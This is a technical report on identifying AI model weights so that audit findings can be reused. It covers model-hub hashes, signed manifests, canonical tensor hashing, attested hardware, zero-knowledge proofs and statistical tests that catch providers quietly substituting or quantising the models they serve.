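An auditor can reuse an earlier finding about a model if all of these conditions hold:

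1. The complete SHA-256 or SHA-3 digest of the file in use matches that of the file tested. The original auditor computed the digest of the tested file, and someone other than the developer computed the digest of the file in use.
2. The match covers every file that affects the finding, including any that the developer keeps beside the weights.
3. The model runs under the conditions of the original test, or any differences are unlikely to change the result for the worse.
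4. The earlier audit tested for the risk that matters now, and its report gives the actual result.
5. No better test has appeared since that could overturn the result.

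## How would an audit register for unmodified models work?

Model hubs already record the hash of every large file, some publishers sign lists of these hashes, and programs that run models on personal computers store the files under their hashes. An audit register could combine these parts. None of them links a hash to audit findings or provides a way to recognise the same weights after someone has repackaged them, so the register would have to add both.

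### File hashes on model hubs

Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository. Git, a version-control system designed for program code, handles files of many gigabytes badly, so the repository holds a small pointer file in place of each large one. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* explains that the pointer gives the large file's SHA-256 hash and size. The pointers still include this hash under Xet, the successor to the company's older storage system, Git LFS. Anyone can therefore learn the hashes of a public model's large files without downloading its weights. Docs.rs' *hf-fetch-model 0.9.7* documents one program that does this with a single web request.

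Finding a model from its hash is harder than the reverse. Triskel Data Deterministic AI wrote in a 2025 answer on Hugging Face's forum, *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*, that Hugging Face had no public lookup of this kind, and it apparently still has none. Hugging Face's *Full-text search* covers model cards (publishers' descriptions of their models), dataset cards and the code of demonstration apps, so it would find a hash only if someone had typed it into one of them.

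A community project, SHA-Index, tries to fill the gap by reading the hashes from the pointer files and collecting them in a public database. When several repositories contain the same file, it treats the earliest upload as the original source, according to SHA-Index's *The Global Registry of Model Provenance*. This rule can credit the wrong person because the original often was never on Hugging Face or has since disappeared, as the official copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 has, according to a reply in the forum thread *Using the HF API for listing models are the following possible?*. An audit register could tolerate such mistakes, because a finding about a file's bytes is true no matter who uploaded them.

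Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, offers lookup by hash. Its *Model versions* documentation describes a service that accepts up to 10,000 SHA-256 hashes in one request and returns the matching models. For single lookups, the site also accepts shorter hashes. In the documentation's example, one of these is the first ten characters of the SHA-256 digest. Short hashes are convenient for finding a model's page, but an attacker can easily make a different file that matches one, so an audit register should accept only full digests.

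### Signed manifests

A hub's hash shows which file the hub is distributing, but not who made it. Publishers can use a digital signature to prove they made the file. They create the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for signing models. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokenizer, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. To verify a copy, the user's software hashes the files again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. Verification fails if even one file has changed or is missing, so a model can't be cleared just because one of its shards matches.

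Publishers can sign with their own long-term keys or with Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an ordinary account and gets a short-lived certificate, so there is no long-term key to lose. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing program for models, released in April 2025.

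Several publishers use these tools:

- NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.
- IBM signs its Granite language models with Sigstore, but IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental.
- Red Hat signs the software packages in which it distributes models, such as Granite 3.1 8B.
- Google's hub, Kaggle, worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that the signature carries the uploader's identity on the hub, so it proves who uploaded the model and not who trained it.

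None of these signatures covers what the model does. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, said on the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that OpenSSF plans to include signed claims about a model in version 2 of the format, such as its score on a test or the fact that it is a quantised version of another model. An audit finding could be such a claim, which would make the signature file a small audit register distributed with the model.

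The design isn't finished. One proposal puts each claim on its own line of a text file, and Maruseac noted that somebody could delete a line. For audits this would be a serious flaw, because a developer could remove an unfavourable finding and leave the rest validly signed. A register that the auditor publishes separately doesn't have this problem. If the auditor also signs each entry and records the signature in a public log, nobody, including the auditor, can later replace the entry without detection.

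### Model hashes on seized computers

Forensic examiners already find model hashes on the machines they examine. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, keeps a manifest for each model that lists the SHA-256 hash and size of its weights, prompt template, licence and settings. It stores each of these components in a file named after its hash. Jeong, Lee and Park (2025) point out in *LangurTrace* that examiners can compare these hashes with those on public hubs.

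The hashes can remain after the model is deleted. Jeong and colleagues downloaded ten models with Ollama, deleted five and recovered the download records of all five from Ollama's log. They got the same result with LM Studio, another local program, but found no trace of deleted models in a third, GPT4All.

An examiner can't rely on Ollama's file names alone, because a user could name any file after an audited model's hash. Binalyze's *AI Models* describes a forensic tool that records whether it read a digest from a manifest or computed it from the file. An audit register should accept matches only from computed digests. The documentation also warns that a model's presence on a computer doesn't prove that anyone ran it.

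### Why the same weights can have different file hashes

A forensic hash set treats every file as a fixed object. This works well for programs, which people usually copy without opening. Model files are different, because people often repackage them without changing any of the weights. Suppose a model has two tensors, A with the weights (0.50, −1.20) and B with (0.30, 0.80). The following changes all produce new file hashes:

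- Sharding: one publisher saves A and B in a single file, and another saves them in two. The second version has two hashes, and neither matches the first.
- Header notes: an uploader adds a line to the free-form notes in a safetensors header.
- Tensor order: a program writes B before A. The software that runs the model finds each tensor by its name, so it loads exactly the same weights.
- Container: someone converts the model from safetensors to GGUF. The new file has a different header and often different names for the tensors, and for some models the converter also rearranges the numbers within a tensor.

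An OpenSSF signature also fails in all these cases, because its manifest consists of file hashes. That is reasonable for a security check, since the user wants exactly what the publisher released. But an auditor could pay to examine the same weights twice because a line in a header differs.

One solution is to repeat the conversion. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, converted the original developer's weights for one model to a 16-bit GGUF file and got exactly the bytes that another publisher had released. An auditor who gets such a match knows that the published file contains the audited weights. But the auditor needs the right version of the conversion software and has to repeat the process for every repackaged copy.

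### Hashing the tensors instead of the files

A more general solution is to hash the weights separately from their packaging. The auditor first puts them into a canonical form, which is a standard layout that comes out the same however the files were arranged:

1. Read the tensors from all the shards, and stop if one is missing or two have the same name.
2. Translate the tensor names into one standard set, and undo any rearrangement that the container requires.
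3. Sort the tensors by name.
4. For each tensor, write out its name, shape and number format, followed by its numbers in a fixed order.
5. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each tensor written this way.
6. Combine these hashes into one.

The sixth step can use a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes the tensor hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. With four tensor hashes h1 to h4, the calculation is:

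- h12 = SHA-256(h1 followed by h2)
- h34 = SHA-256(h3 followed by h4)
- root = SHA-256(h12 followed by h34)

If any weight changes, the root changes too. The rules must also specify how to handle a level with an odd number of hashes, for instance by adding a fixed filler value.

Hashing the four tensor hashes together would also give a single value, but the tree makes it possible to check part of a model. Suppose a machine holds only the third tensor. With h4 and h12 from the register, it can compute h3, then h34, then the root, and compare the root with the registered one. A model with 581 tensors needs a tree of ten levels, so checking one tensor takes at most ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes. When a model is too large for one computer, each machine can check its own part.

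A register's designer must decide how much variation the canonical form should ignore. For example, every bfloat16 number has an exact 32-bit equivalent, so someone can save the same weights in a file twice as large. Software running the 32-bit copy may calculate with more precision and give slightly different answers. Including the number format in the hash, as in step 4, is more cautious because the 32-bit copy then gets a different root and the auditor has to look at it.

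The register should also keep the ordinary file hashes. They are quicker to compare, and they cover the parts of a file that the canonical form leaves out, which in the older pickle format can include harmful code. The program that reads the tensors in step 1 must interpret a file exactly as the software that runs the model does. It must therefore reject any file that contains two tensors with the same name, because it might hash one while the model used the other.

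### Sentry

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that hashes a model's tensors in this way, but for a different purpose. It checks a model every time a computer loads it, because an insider can tamper with files that have already passed a check. The paper cites an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's models. With ordinary software, these checks are slow. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the hash function.

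Sentry does the hashing on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. SHA-256 normally has to process a file's blocks one after another, which makes poor use of a GPU's thousands of parallel calculations. Sentry therefore divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes them all independently and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Gan and Ghodsi tried three arrangements:

- Coalesced hashing copies all tensors into one continuous stretch of memory first, which takes as much extra memory as the model itself (8.6 gigabytes for GPT2-XL).
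- Per-layer hashing builds a separate tree for each tensor and then combines the roots. It needs only 54 megabytes extra for GPT2-XL but is usually the slowest.
- In-place hashing reads all the tensors where they are. It needs equally little memory and is usually the fastest.

In-place hashing was between 11 times (GPT-2 with SHA-256) and 269 times (GPT2-XL with SHA-3) faster than the same hash function on an ordinary processor. SHA-256 gained less because modern processors have special instructions for it. If the 26 seconds for GPT2-XL was also measured with SHA-3, Sentry would have cut it to about a tenth of a second. Four different NVIDIA GPUs produced identical digests, and Sentry doesn't yet support other makes.

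An audit register wouldn't need this speed to add a model. At 26 seconds for 8.6 gigabytes, an ordinary processor would hash a 16-gigabyte model in under a minute and a model with a trillion 16-bit weights in about an hour and forty minutes, which is very little work compared with an audit. The speed matters to a company that wants to confirm, each time its servers start, that they have loaded the audited weights.

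Per-layer hashing is closest to what a register needs, because it gives each tensor its own hash. But Sentry's published algorithms hash only the numbers, in the order the PyTorch software lists the tensors. A register would also have to sort the tensors and include their names and shapes, as the canonical form does. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that whoever runs Sentry is honest, so a digest from a company's own server doesn't prove to an outside auditor what the server is running.

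### What an entry must cover besides the weights

A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay identical, so a register entry must also identify everything else that affected the test:

| Part | What the entry should record |
| --- | --- |
| Tokenizer, configuration and chat template | The hash of each; in a GGUF file they are inside the model file, so the auditor has to extract them first |
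| Adapters | The hash of each adapter and how strongly the software applies it, or "none" |
| Inference code (the software that runs the model) | Its name, exact version and, if possible, the hash of the program |
| System prompt | The exact text, or its hash if the text is confidential |
| Sampling settings | Every value, including those left at their defaults |

Sampling settings control how the software chooses each token. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one at random. The temperature setting determines how often it picks unlikely tokens, and the top-p setting excludes the least likely ones.

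Local programs often save these parts separately from the weights. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) reports that Ollama lets users define a new model by changing only the temperature or the system prompt. Two such models can share one weight file, which stays on the disk until the user deletes both. LM Studio saves the system prompt, temperature and similar settings in preset files. An examiner can therefore often reconstruct how someone set up a model, but not by matching the weight file alone.

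### Names, commits and hashes

An audit report has to identify exactly which model the auditor tested before a finding can go into a register. A name isn't enough. Maruseac mentioned that several accounts on Hugging Face publish models called Llama, but only one belongs to Meta, the real developer. Some of the others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that users shouldn't trust a name. Even a genuine publisher can replace the files in a repository and keep the name.

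A commit identifier is much better. Git assigns one to each saved state of a repository, including the pointer files, which contain the SHA-256 hashes of the weight files. If a report gives the repository and the commit, readers can look up the hashes unless the publisher deletes the repository, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Git also normally computes commit identifiers with SHA-1, which is no longer collision-resistant. An audit report should therefore print the SHA-256 hashes, which takes only a few lines.

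### A sample entry

The following entry is for an invented model with eight billion weights. Its digests are also invented, and shortened to fit the table. A real entry would give full digests.

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Heron-8B-Chat, from Heron Labs (for information only, not for matching) |
| Source | Repository heron-labs/heron-8b-chat, commit 5e1c… |
| Weight files | Four safetensors shards, 16.1 GB in total: 91c4…, 0be7…, d35a…, 6f28… |
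| Canonical weights | Merkle root a27d…, 291 tensors, bfloat16 |
| Configuration | c802… |
| Tokenizer | 17fe… |
| Chat template | 4b90… |
| Adapters | None |
| Inference code | ExampleServe 2.3.1, program hash e66b… |
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, at most 1,024 tokens per answer |
| Tools and outside filters | None |
| Test | 500 requests for help with writing malware (file hash 38d1…), one attempt each, graded by two people |
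| Result | The model declined 485 of 500 requests (97%); full answers in file f05c… |
| Not tested | Conversations of several turns, other kinds of harm, attacks that involve further training |
| Auditor and date | Example Audit Ltd, 14 September 2026 |
| Signature | Signed by the auditor, public log entry 20418 |

Suppose a company uses Heron-8B-Chat to answer customers' questions, and an auditor has access to its server. The company has joined the four shards into one file, so the file's hash isn't in the register. The auditor computes the Merkle root and gets a27d…, which shows that the weights are the ones Example Audit tested. The configuration, tokenizer, chat template, software and sampling settings also match, and there are no adapters.

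The company has written its own system prompt, which doesn't match the one in the entry. The auditor can reuse any finding that depends only on the weights, such as how many there are, but can't assume that the model still declines 97% of the 500 requests. Since the entry identifies those requests, the auditor can run the same test with the company's prompt and compare the results.

### How many models a register could cover

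A forensic hash set is worthwhile because a few files appear on very many computers. Model downloads are similarly concentrated. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the hub's 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads. According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads.

At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of about $4,400 per model, testing the top 200 models would cost about $900,000. Testing the top 1.5% of the more than two million models, which is over 30,000 models, would cost more than $130 million. A register could therefore cover half of all downloads fairly cheaply, but covering nearly all of them would probably be too expensive.

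Auditing the top 200 would probably cost less than this, because many popular models are small and don't need agent tests. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, and the most downloaded was one that detects explicit images. This also means that the models responsible for half of all downloads don't account for half of the risk.

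Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that a company may download a model once and then serve it to many people, while automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly. But the report also finds that download counts correlate strongly with the other available usage data.

Derivatives are the main obstacle to wide coverage. Laufer and colleagues traced the descendants of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, and found 146 over five generations. Of these, 18 descended directly from IBM's original, five of them fine-tuned and 13 quantised. More popular models have far more derivatives. Constellation Research, quoting a 2026 report by Hugging Face, gives 151,448 for Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 for Google's models. People added about 200 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, far more than auditors could test. Such counts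 usually depend on what uploaders declare about a model's origin, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Most of these derivatives have few users, but derivatives as a group account for a large share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of downloads on Hugging Face went to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with further general training and 4% to quantised ones, so at least 41% went to derivatives. A register that contained only base models would miss all of these. However, some derivatives are popular, official releases. For example, developers usually make the chat version of a model by fine-tuning their own base model, and an auditor can test and register the chat version like any other. Exact matching is useful whenever many people use the same copy of a model, whether or not the model is a derivative.

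Quantised models need their own entries for the same reason. Liu and Tsai point out that publishers sign the full-precision weights, while people who run models on their own computers typically use a quantised file that somebody else made. In August 2026 they examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, which came from 61 publishers. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the publisher's quantised file from that record alone. For four of the repositories, they worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight quantised files exactly.

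If publishers kept better records, an auditor could prove which registered model a quantised file came from. Until they do, the simplest approach is to audit the most popular quantised files directly.

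## How can an auditor check the weights behind a remote service?

A forensic examiner holds the disk and can hash every file on it. Someone who uses a hosted model only sends text to a company's server and gets text back, so they have no weight files to hash. Unless the company lets auditors onto its servers, they are in the same position and need other evidence of which weights produced the answers.

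### The Llama 4 Maverick case

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of its language model Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score was for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

LMArena responded three days later that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site added the downloadable version to its ranking, where it placed below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews. The Decoder (2025) reports that LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the original comparisons so that people could see what the voters had preferred.

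Meta described the tested model as a chat-optimised version it had been experimenting with. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules didn't explicitly forbid customised models, and that the entry's name included "Experimental". Even so, anyone who thought the score applied to the released weights was mistaken.

If LMArena had listed the hashes of the tested weights, anyone could have compared them with the hashes of the released files on Hugging Face. But a company can publish the hash of one model and answer requests with another, so readers would still have had to trust whoever supplied the hash.

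### Commitments and attested hardware

A published hash is still useful, because the provider can't later claim that it meant different weights. Cryptographers call this a commitment. The hash reveals nothing practical about a secret model's weights, but if the model is open, anyone can look up the hash and identify it. To hide which model it uses, a provider can hash the weights together with a secret random value, a standard technique that *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also describes.

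A provider can show which weights a server has loaded by using a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else, including the computer's owner. The processor also encrypts the enclave's memory. The chip contains a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. It uses the key to sign hashes of the software running in the enclave, and that software can hash a weight file and have the result signed too. Anyone can check the signed statement, called an attestation, with the chip maker's public key.

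Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for both the audit and the later service:

1. The auditor and the provider check the enclave's attestation, so they know which software it runs.
2. The provider sends the weights and the auditor sends the test program and questions, all encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the test. It signs the result together with the hashes of the weights, program and questions, and publishes this statement in a public log.
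4. To serve users, the provider loads the weights into an enclave, which hashes them and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the log.
5. With each answer, the user gets a signed statement that links it to the weights and the audit result.

The log is in effect an audit register. The auditor never sees the weights. The developer can't train the model on the questions because it never sees them.

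The prototype was expensive, mostly because it didn't use a GPU. It ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B in an enclave on ordinary processors at Amazon, where 100,000 tokens cost $5.80. The same work cost $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. Some newer NVIDIA GPUs support enclaves, and Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested one with a similar model in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. With 64 simultaneous requests, the enclave reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, a loss of 3%. With a single request, the loss was 15%. Guo and colleagues note that providers using other chips, such as Google's TPUs, would have to rebuild much of their infrastructure.

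Apple already runs a service of this general kind, Private Cloud Compute, whose servers handle AI requests from Apple devices. Schnabl and colleagues compare its openness with that of their own system, whose software anyone can rebuild and inspect.

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from different makers. An attacker would then have to break every enclave to fake the result, but would need to break only one to steal the weights or the audit questions.

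The provider can also run an attested server for some customers and an ordinary one for the rest. A published attestation therefore isn't enough, and users have to check the statement that comes with each answer.

A large model may also not fit into the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues let the provider quantise the model inside an enclave, which signs the hashes of the original and quantised versions. This avoids a problem that Liu and Tsai found, which is that honest copies differ slightly when the quantisation is repeated on different computers. A check that allowed for these differences could reliably detect tampering only if it affected at least 0.2% of the weights, or about two million weights in their example.

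But proof that a quantised model came from a particular original doesn't show that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues would let a provider serve the full model based on an audit of the quantised one. In their tests, the quantised model in the enclave correctly answered 51.4% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the 16-bit version on a GPU correctly answered 58.9%. The 16-bit version could also take longer inputs, which may explain part of the gap.

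### Why identical weights can give different answers

An auditor who has a copy of the weights might try to check a service without enclaves by running the same prompt on both and comparing the answers. Models usually choose tokens at random, but most software can turn this off and always pick the likeliest token. Cai and colleagues did so with 100 prompts, and the answers from commercial services still never exactly matched those they generated themselves.

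The same weights can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. In the bfloat16 format, the next number after 256 is 258, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two ones together first gives 258. A server may change the order of such additions depending on how many other requests it is handling, and different chips use different orders. The effect is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always picking the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers.

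These deviations follow patterns. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that they can reveal the hardware and software behind a service when the model is already known. An auditor who notices a small deviation therefore has to work out whether the provider changed the weights or just moved them to another machine.

Karvonen and colleagues reduce the problem by controlling the randomness. To pick a token, typical software adds a random number to each token's score and takes the highest total. If the provider tells the auditor the starting value (seed) of its random number generator, the auditor can reproduce the random numbers. Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.02 for "cat", 5.01 for "dog" and 1.30 for "violin". Rounding could plausibly explain the service choosing "dog", but if it chose "violin", something else is different.

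In the paper's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens almost perfectly separated a 4-bit version of a model from the original. The method adds no overhead for the provider, and it works without the provider's help if the service lets users turn off the randomness.

The check becomes less sensitive when the auditor has to accept more kinds of hardware. With one model, the researchers struggled to detect that a provider had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when they allowed for two types of GPU, but it was much easier when the GPUs matched.

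A provider can also send a compressed record of the model's internal values, and an auditor can then detect 4-bit quantisation from just two tokens. But the record shows only that the right model processed the text. A dishonest provider could generate the answer with a different model, then run the finished text through the right one to produce the record.

### Proofs and random checks

All these comparisons need a copy of the weights, which developers of closed models won't hand out. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a copy. The provider commits to its weights, then produces a mathematical proof that a given output follows from those weights and the prompt. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

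Producing the proof takes far too long for everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues cite two systems:

| Model | Time to prove one token | Time for a 2,000-token answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2,646 seconds | 61 days |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 803 seconds | 19 days |

They published these figures in November 2025. Both models are small by current standards. Guo and colleagues add that existing systems of this kind restrict the model to whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern GPUs.

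IMMACULATE, the auditing system that Guo and colleagues built, makes proofs affordable by demanding very few of them:

1. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision weights.
2. For each answer, the server saves the scores from which it chose the tokens and sends the user a hash of them. This takes about a kilobyte per token for the largest open models, and the server can delete the scores after a deadline.
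3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof.
4. The server repeats the calculation with the committed weights, but keeps the token choices from the original answer. It then proves how far the original scores were from the recalculated ones.

Keeping the original choices prevents one rounding difference from making the two calculations diverge. To compare the scores, the system converts them to probabilities and measures how much probability would have to move between tokens to make the two sets equal. For a model with 70 billion weights, this distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens when the provider honestly ran the 16-bit version, at 1.7% when it ran an 8-bit quantised version, and at 11% when it substituted a model with eight billion weights.

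The system flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed the limit. It caught between 42% and 99% of answers from smaller substitute models, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from 8-bit versions. The few thousand test requests produced no false alarms, so Guo and colleagues used a statistical model of rare events to estimate that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000.

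A low detection rate is good enough if the auditor checks many answers. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the system catches 1% of the dishonest answers. Each check then has one chance in 1,000 of exposing the provider, and the number of checks for a 95% chance of at least one detection is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000.

Guo and colleagues would make 3,000 checks a day and reject a provider only after four alarms in one day, to protect honest providers. A cheating provider would still have at least a 30% chance of being rejected each day, and less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of lasting a month.

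Saving the scores slowed the servers by 1% or less. Producing a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the original answer, but a busy service has to prove so few answers that the total added computation is negligible.

Guo and colleagues' prototype runs the recalculation in an Intel enclave, so users still have to trust Intel, although the researchers advertise the system as working without trusted hardware. The GPUs need no special features. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust Intel but would take much more computation.

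The system also assumes that the provider cheats to save money, does so on at least a tenth of requests, and can't recognise the auditor. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that wants to cut its computing bill, but a safety auditor may worry more about a company that gives a few selected customers a model without safeguards. Random checks through ordinary accounts would probably never reach that model.

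### Statistical tests on answers

If the provider won't cooperate, the auditor can only study the text the service returns. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) do this in *Model Equality Testing* with a two-sample test, which checks whether two collections of answers could have come from the same source. They send 25 prompts about ten times each to the service and to a reference copy of the model, and limit each answer to 50 tokens. They then take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where the tokens match.

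Suppose two answers from the same source, whether the reference or the service, share 20 tokens on average, but an answer from the reference and one from the service share only 14. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If both used the same model, it would be close to zero. To check whether 12 could be due to chance, the program repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the statistic. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 12 or more, the service fails the test.

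With about 250 answers from each side, the test detected changes such as quantisation in a median of 77.4% of trials. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine commercial providers of Llama models, with each endpoint offering one model from one provider. Each check cost less than a dollar, and 11 endpoints failed. Chance alone would explain only one or two of these failures.

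Cai and colleagues found the test much weaker. It detected quantisation in smaller models less than 20% of the time. With larger models, it did no better than chance when the service sent only a fifth of requests to the quantised version. The 77.4% also covers coarser changes, such as 4-bit quantisation and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text), which may explain part of the difference.

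Honest services also differ, because each provider chooses its own temperature, default system prompt and penalties for repeated words. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for these differences. The test uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how unlikely each answer is, finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still very unlikely. It raises an alarm if the count is higher than any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce.

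With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. When Mei and colleagues replaced a tenth of the answers with another model's, the test raised the alarm in at least 69% of audits for 13 of the 16 combinations. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, set to tolerate the same configurations, never raised the alarm. But when the answers were long, the new test almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model as served by its developer.

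Two other results show how hard it is to draw conclusions about weights from such a test. One service, which adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, although nothing suggests that its weights were wrong. Services that openly used 4-bit versions of the weights passed nearly every audit with short answers, and three of them passed with long answers too.

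For closed models, the auditor has no weights to calculate with, but can compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five simple questions, such as choosing a number at random, 50 times each. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the frequencies identify them. In tests with 16 current models, the method nearly always detected when one replaced another. An audit cost less than five US cents for each of the four models whose costs they calculated. This method too reacts to changed instructions. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes to its prompt, although its weights were the same.

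Auditors have reason to check resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to well-known models and tested three of them, where 11 of the 24 endpoints checked failed an identity check. For one Gemini model, accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% on Google's own service to about 37% on the unofficial ones. The unofficial services' scores for harmful output were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so a safety finding about the official model could be badly wrong for these services. The paper treats a fingerprint match as supporting evidence, not proof, of which model answered.

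Miao and colleagues' method can't detect a model swap by the developer, because the reference answers come from the developer's own service. An auditor could address this by recording the service's answers to questions on the day of the audit and asking the same questions later. A provider who recognised the questions could still send them to the audited model.

The tests are sensitive to more than the weights, which can be an advantage. Karvonen and colleagues describe a software bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its models from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A check of the weights alone would have found nothing wrong, but an earlier audit's findings might no longer have held.

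### What each method proves

| Method | Access needed | What it proves | Who must be trusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attested hardware | The provider runs the model in enclaves and gives users signed statements | The enclave that gave this answer had loaded weights with this hash | The chip maker, and whoever checked the enclave's software |
| Proofs of computation, as in IMMACULATE | The provider publishes a hash, saves scores and proves answers on demand | The checked answers are close to what the committed weights would give | Intel in the prototype; no hardware maker with zero-knowledge proofs |
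| Statistical tests | Answers from the service, and a reference copy or service | Strictly, nothing about the weights; a failure is evidence that the service behaves differently from the reference | Whoever supplies the reference |

Only the first two methods connect a service to a hash, such as the canonical tensor hash described earlier, that an auditor could look up in a register. Both need the provider's cooperation. Statistical tests are cheap enough to run every day, so an auditor could use them between stronger checks and ask for a new attestation when a service starts to fail them.

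### Keeping a copy for later disclosure

A proposal for developers of the most advanced models combines several of these methods. The developer would include a hash in the name of every version it deploys, so that any update changes the name, and would run the model so that its answers are reproducible. It would run the safety tests for its system card, the report that accompanies a new model, in trusted hardware that records the complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation. It would also place an identical copy of the deployed model in escrow and commit to a schedule for releasing it. The copy could, for example, be released once public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks.

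After the release, anyone could hash the copy and repeat the tests. Before then, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model produced particular outputs, but at the speeds above this would be practical only for very short outputs.

The copy would do the same job for an audit register as NIST's shelves of boxed software do for the NSRL. But a court can get NIST's originals whenever it needs them, while a customer who relies on a model today might have to wait years for the copy. The copy also wouldn't prove by itself that the service had used those weights. To show that, users would need to have kept their prompts, answers and settings, and to rerun the prompts with the same settings on the same kind of hardware and software.

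Whoever held the copy would have to protect it from theft for as long as the model was dangerous or valuable. Someone would also have to decide when the condition for release had been met, and a developer with something to hide would have reason to argue that it hadn't.

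## What do fine-tuning, quantisation and merging do to the bytes?

Fine-tuning, quantisation, merging and even re-saving all change a model's file hash. But they change different parts of the file, so an auditor might still recognise parts of a derived model by hashing smaller pieces.

### How one training step changes a stored weight

Most large models store their weights in bfloat16. Its seven mantissa bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Between 2^−7 (about 0.0078) and 2^−6 (about 0.0156), neighbouring values lie 2^−14, or about 0.000061, apart. The format has no exact value for 0.01, so the file holds the nearest one, 0.0100098. Two small updates to this weight have different effects:

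| Update | Exact result | Stored value | Stored bits (sign, exponent, mantissa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0100098 | 0.0100098 | 0 01111000 0100100 |
| +0.00002 | 0.0100298 | 0.0100098 | 0 01111000 0100100 |
| +0.00004 | 0.0100498 | 0.0100708 | 0 01111000 0100101 |

An update of 0.00002 is less than half the spacing, so rounding removes it. An update of 0.00004 is more than half, so the software rounds up to the next value, which changes the last bit from 0 to 1. Changing that one bit gives the file a completely different hash.

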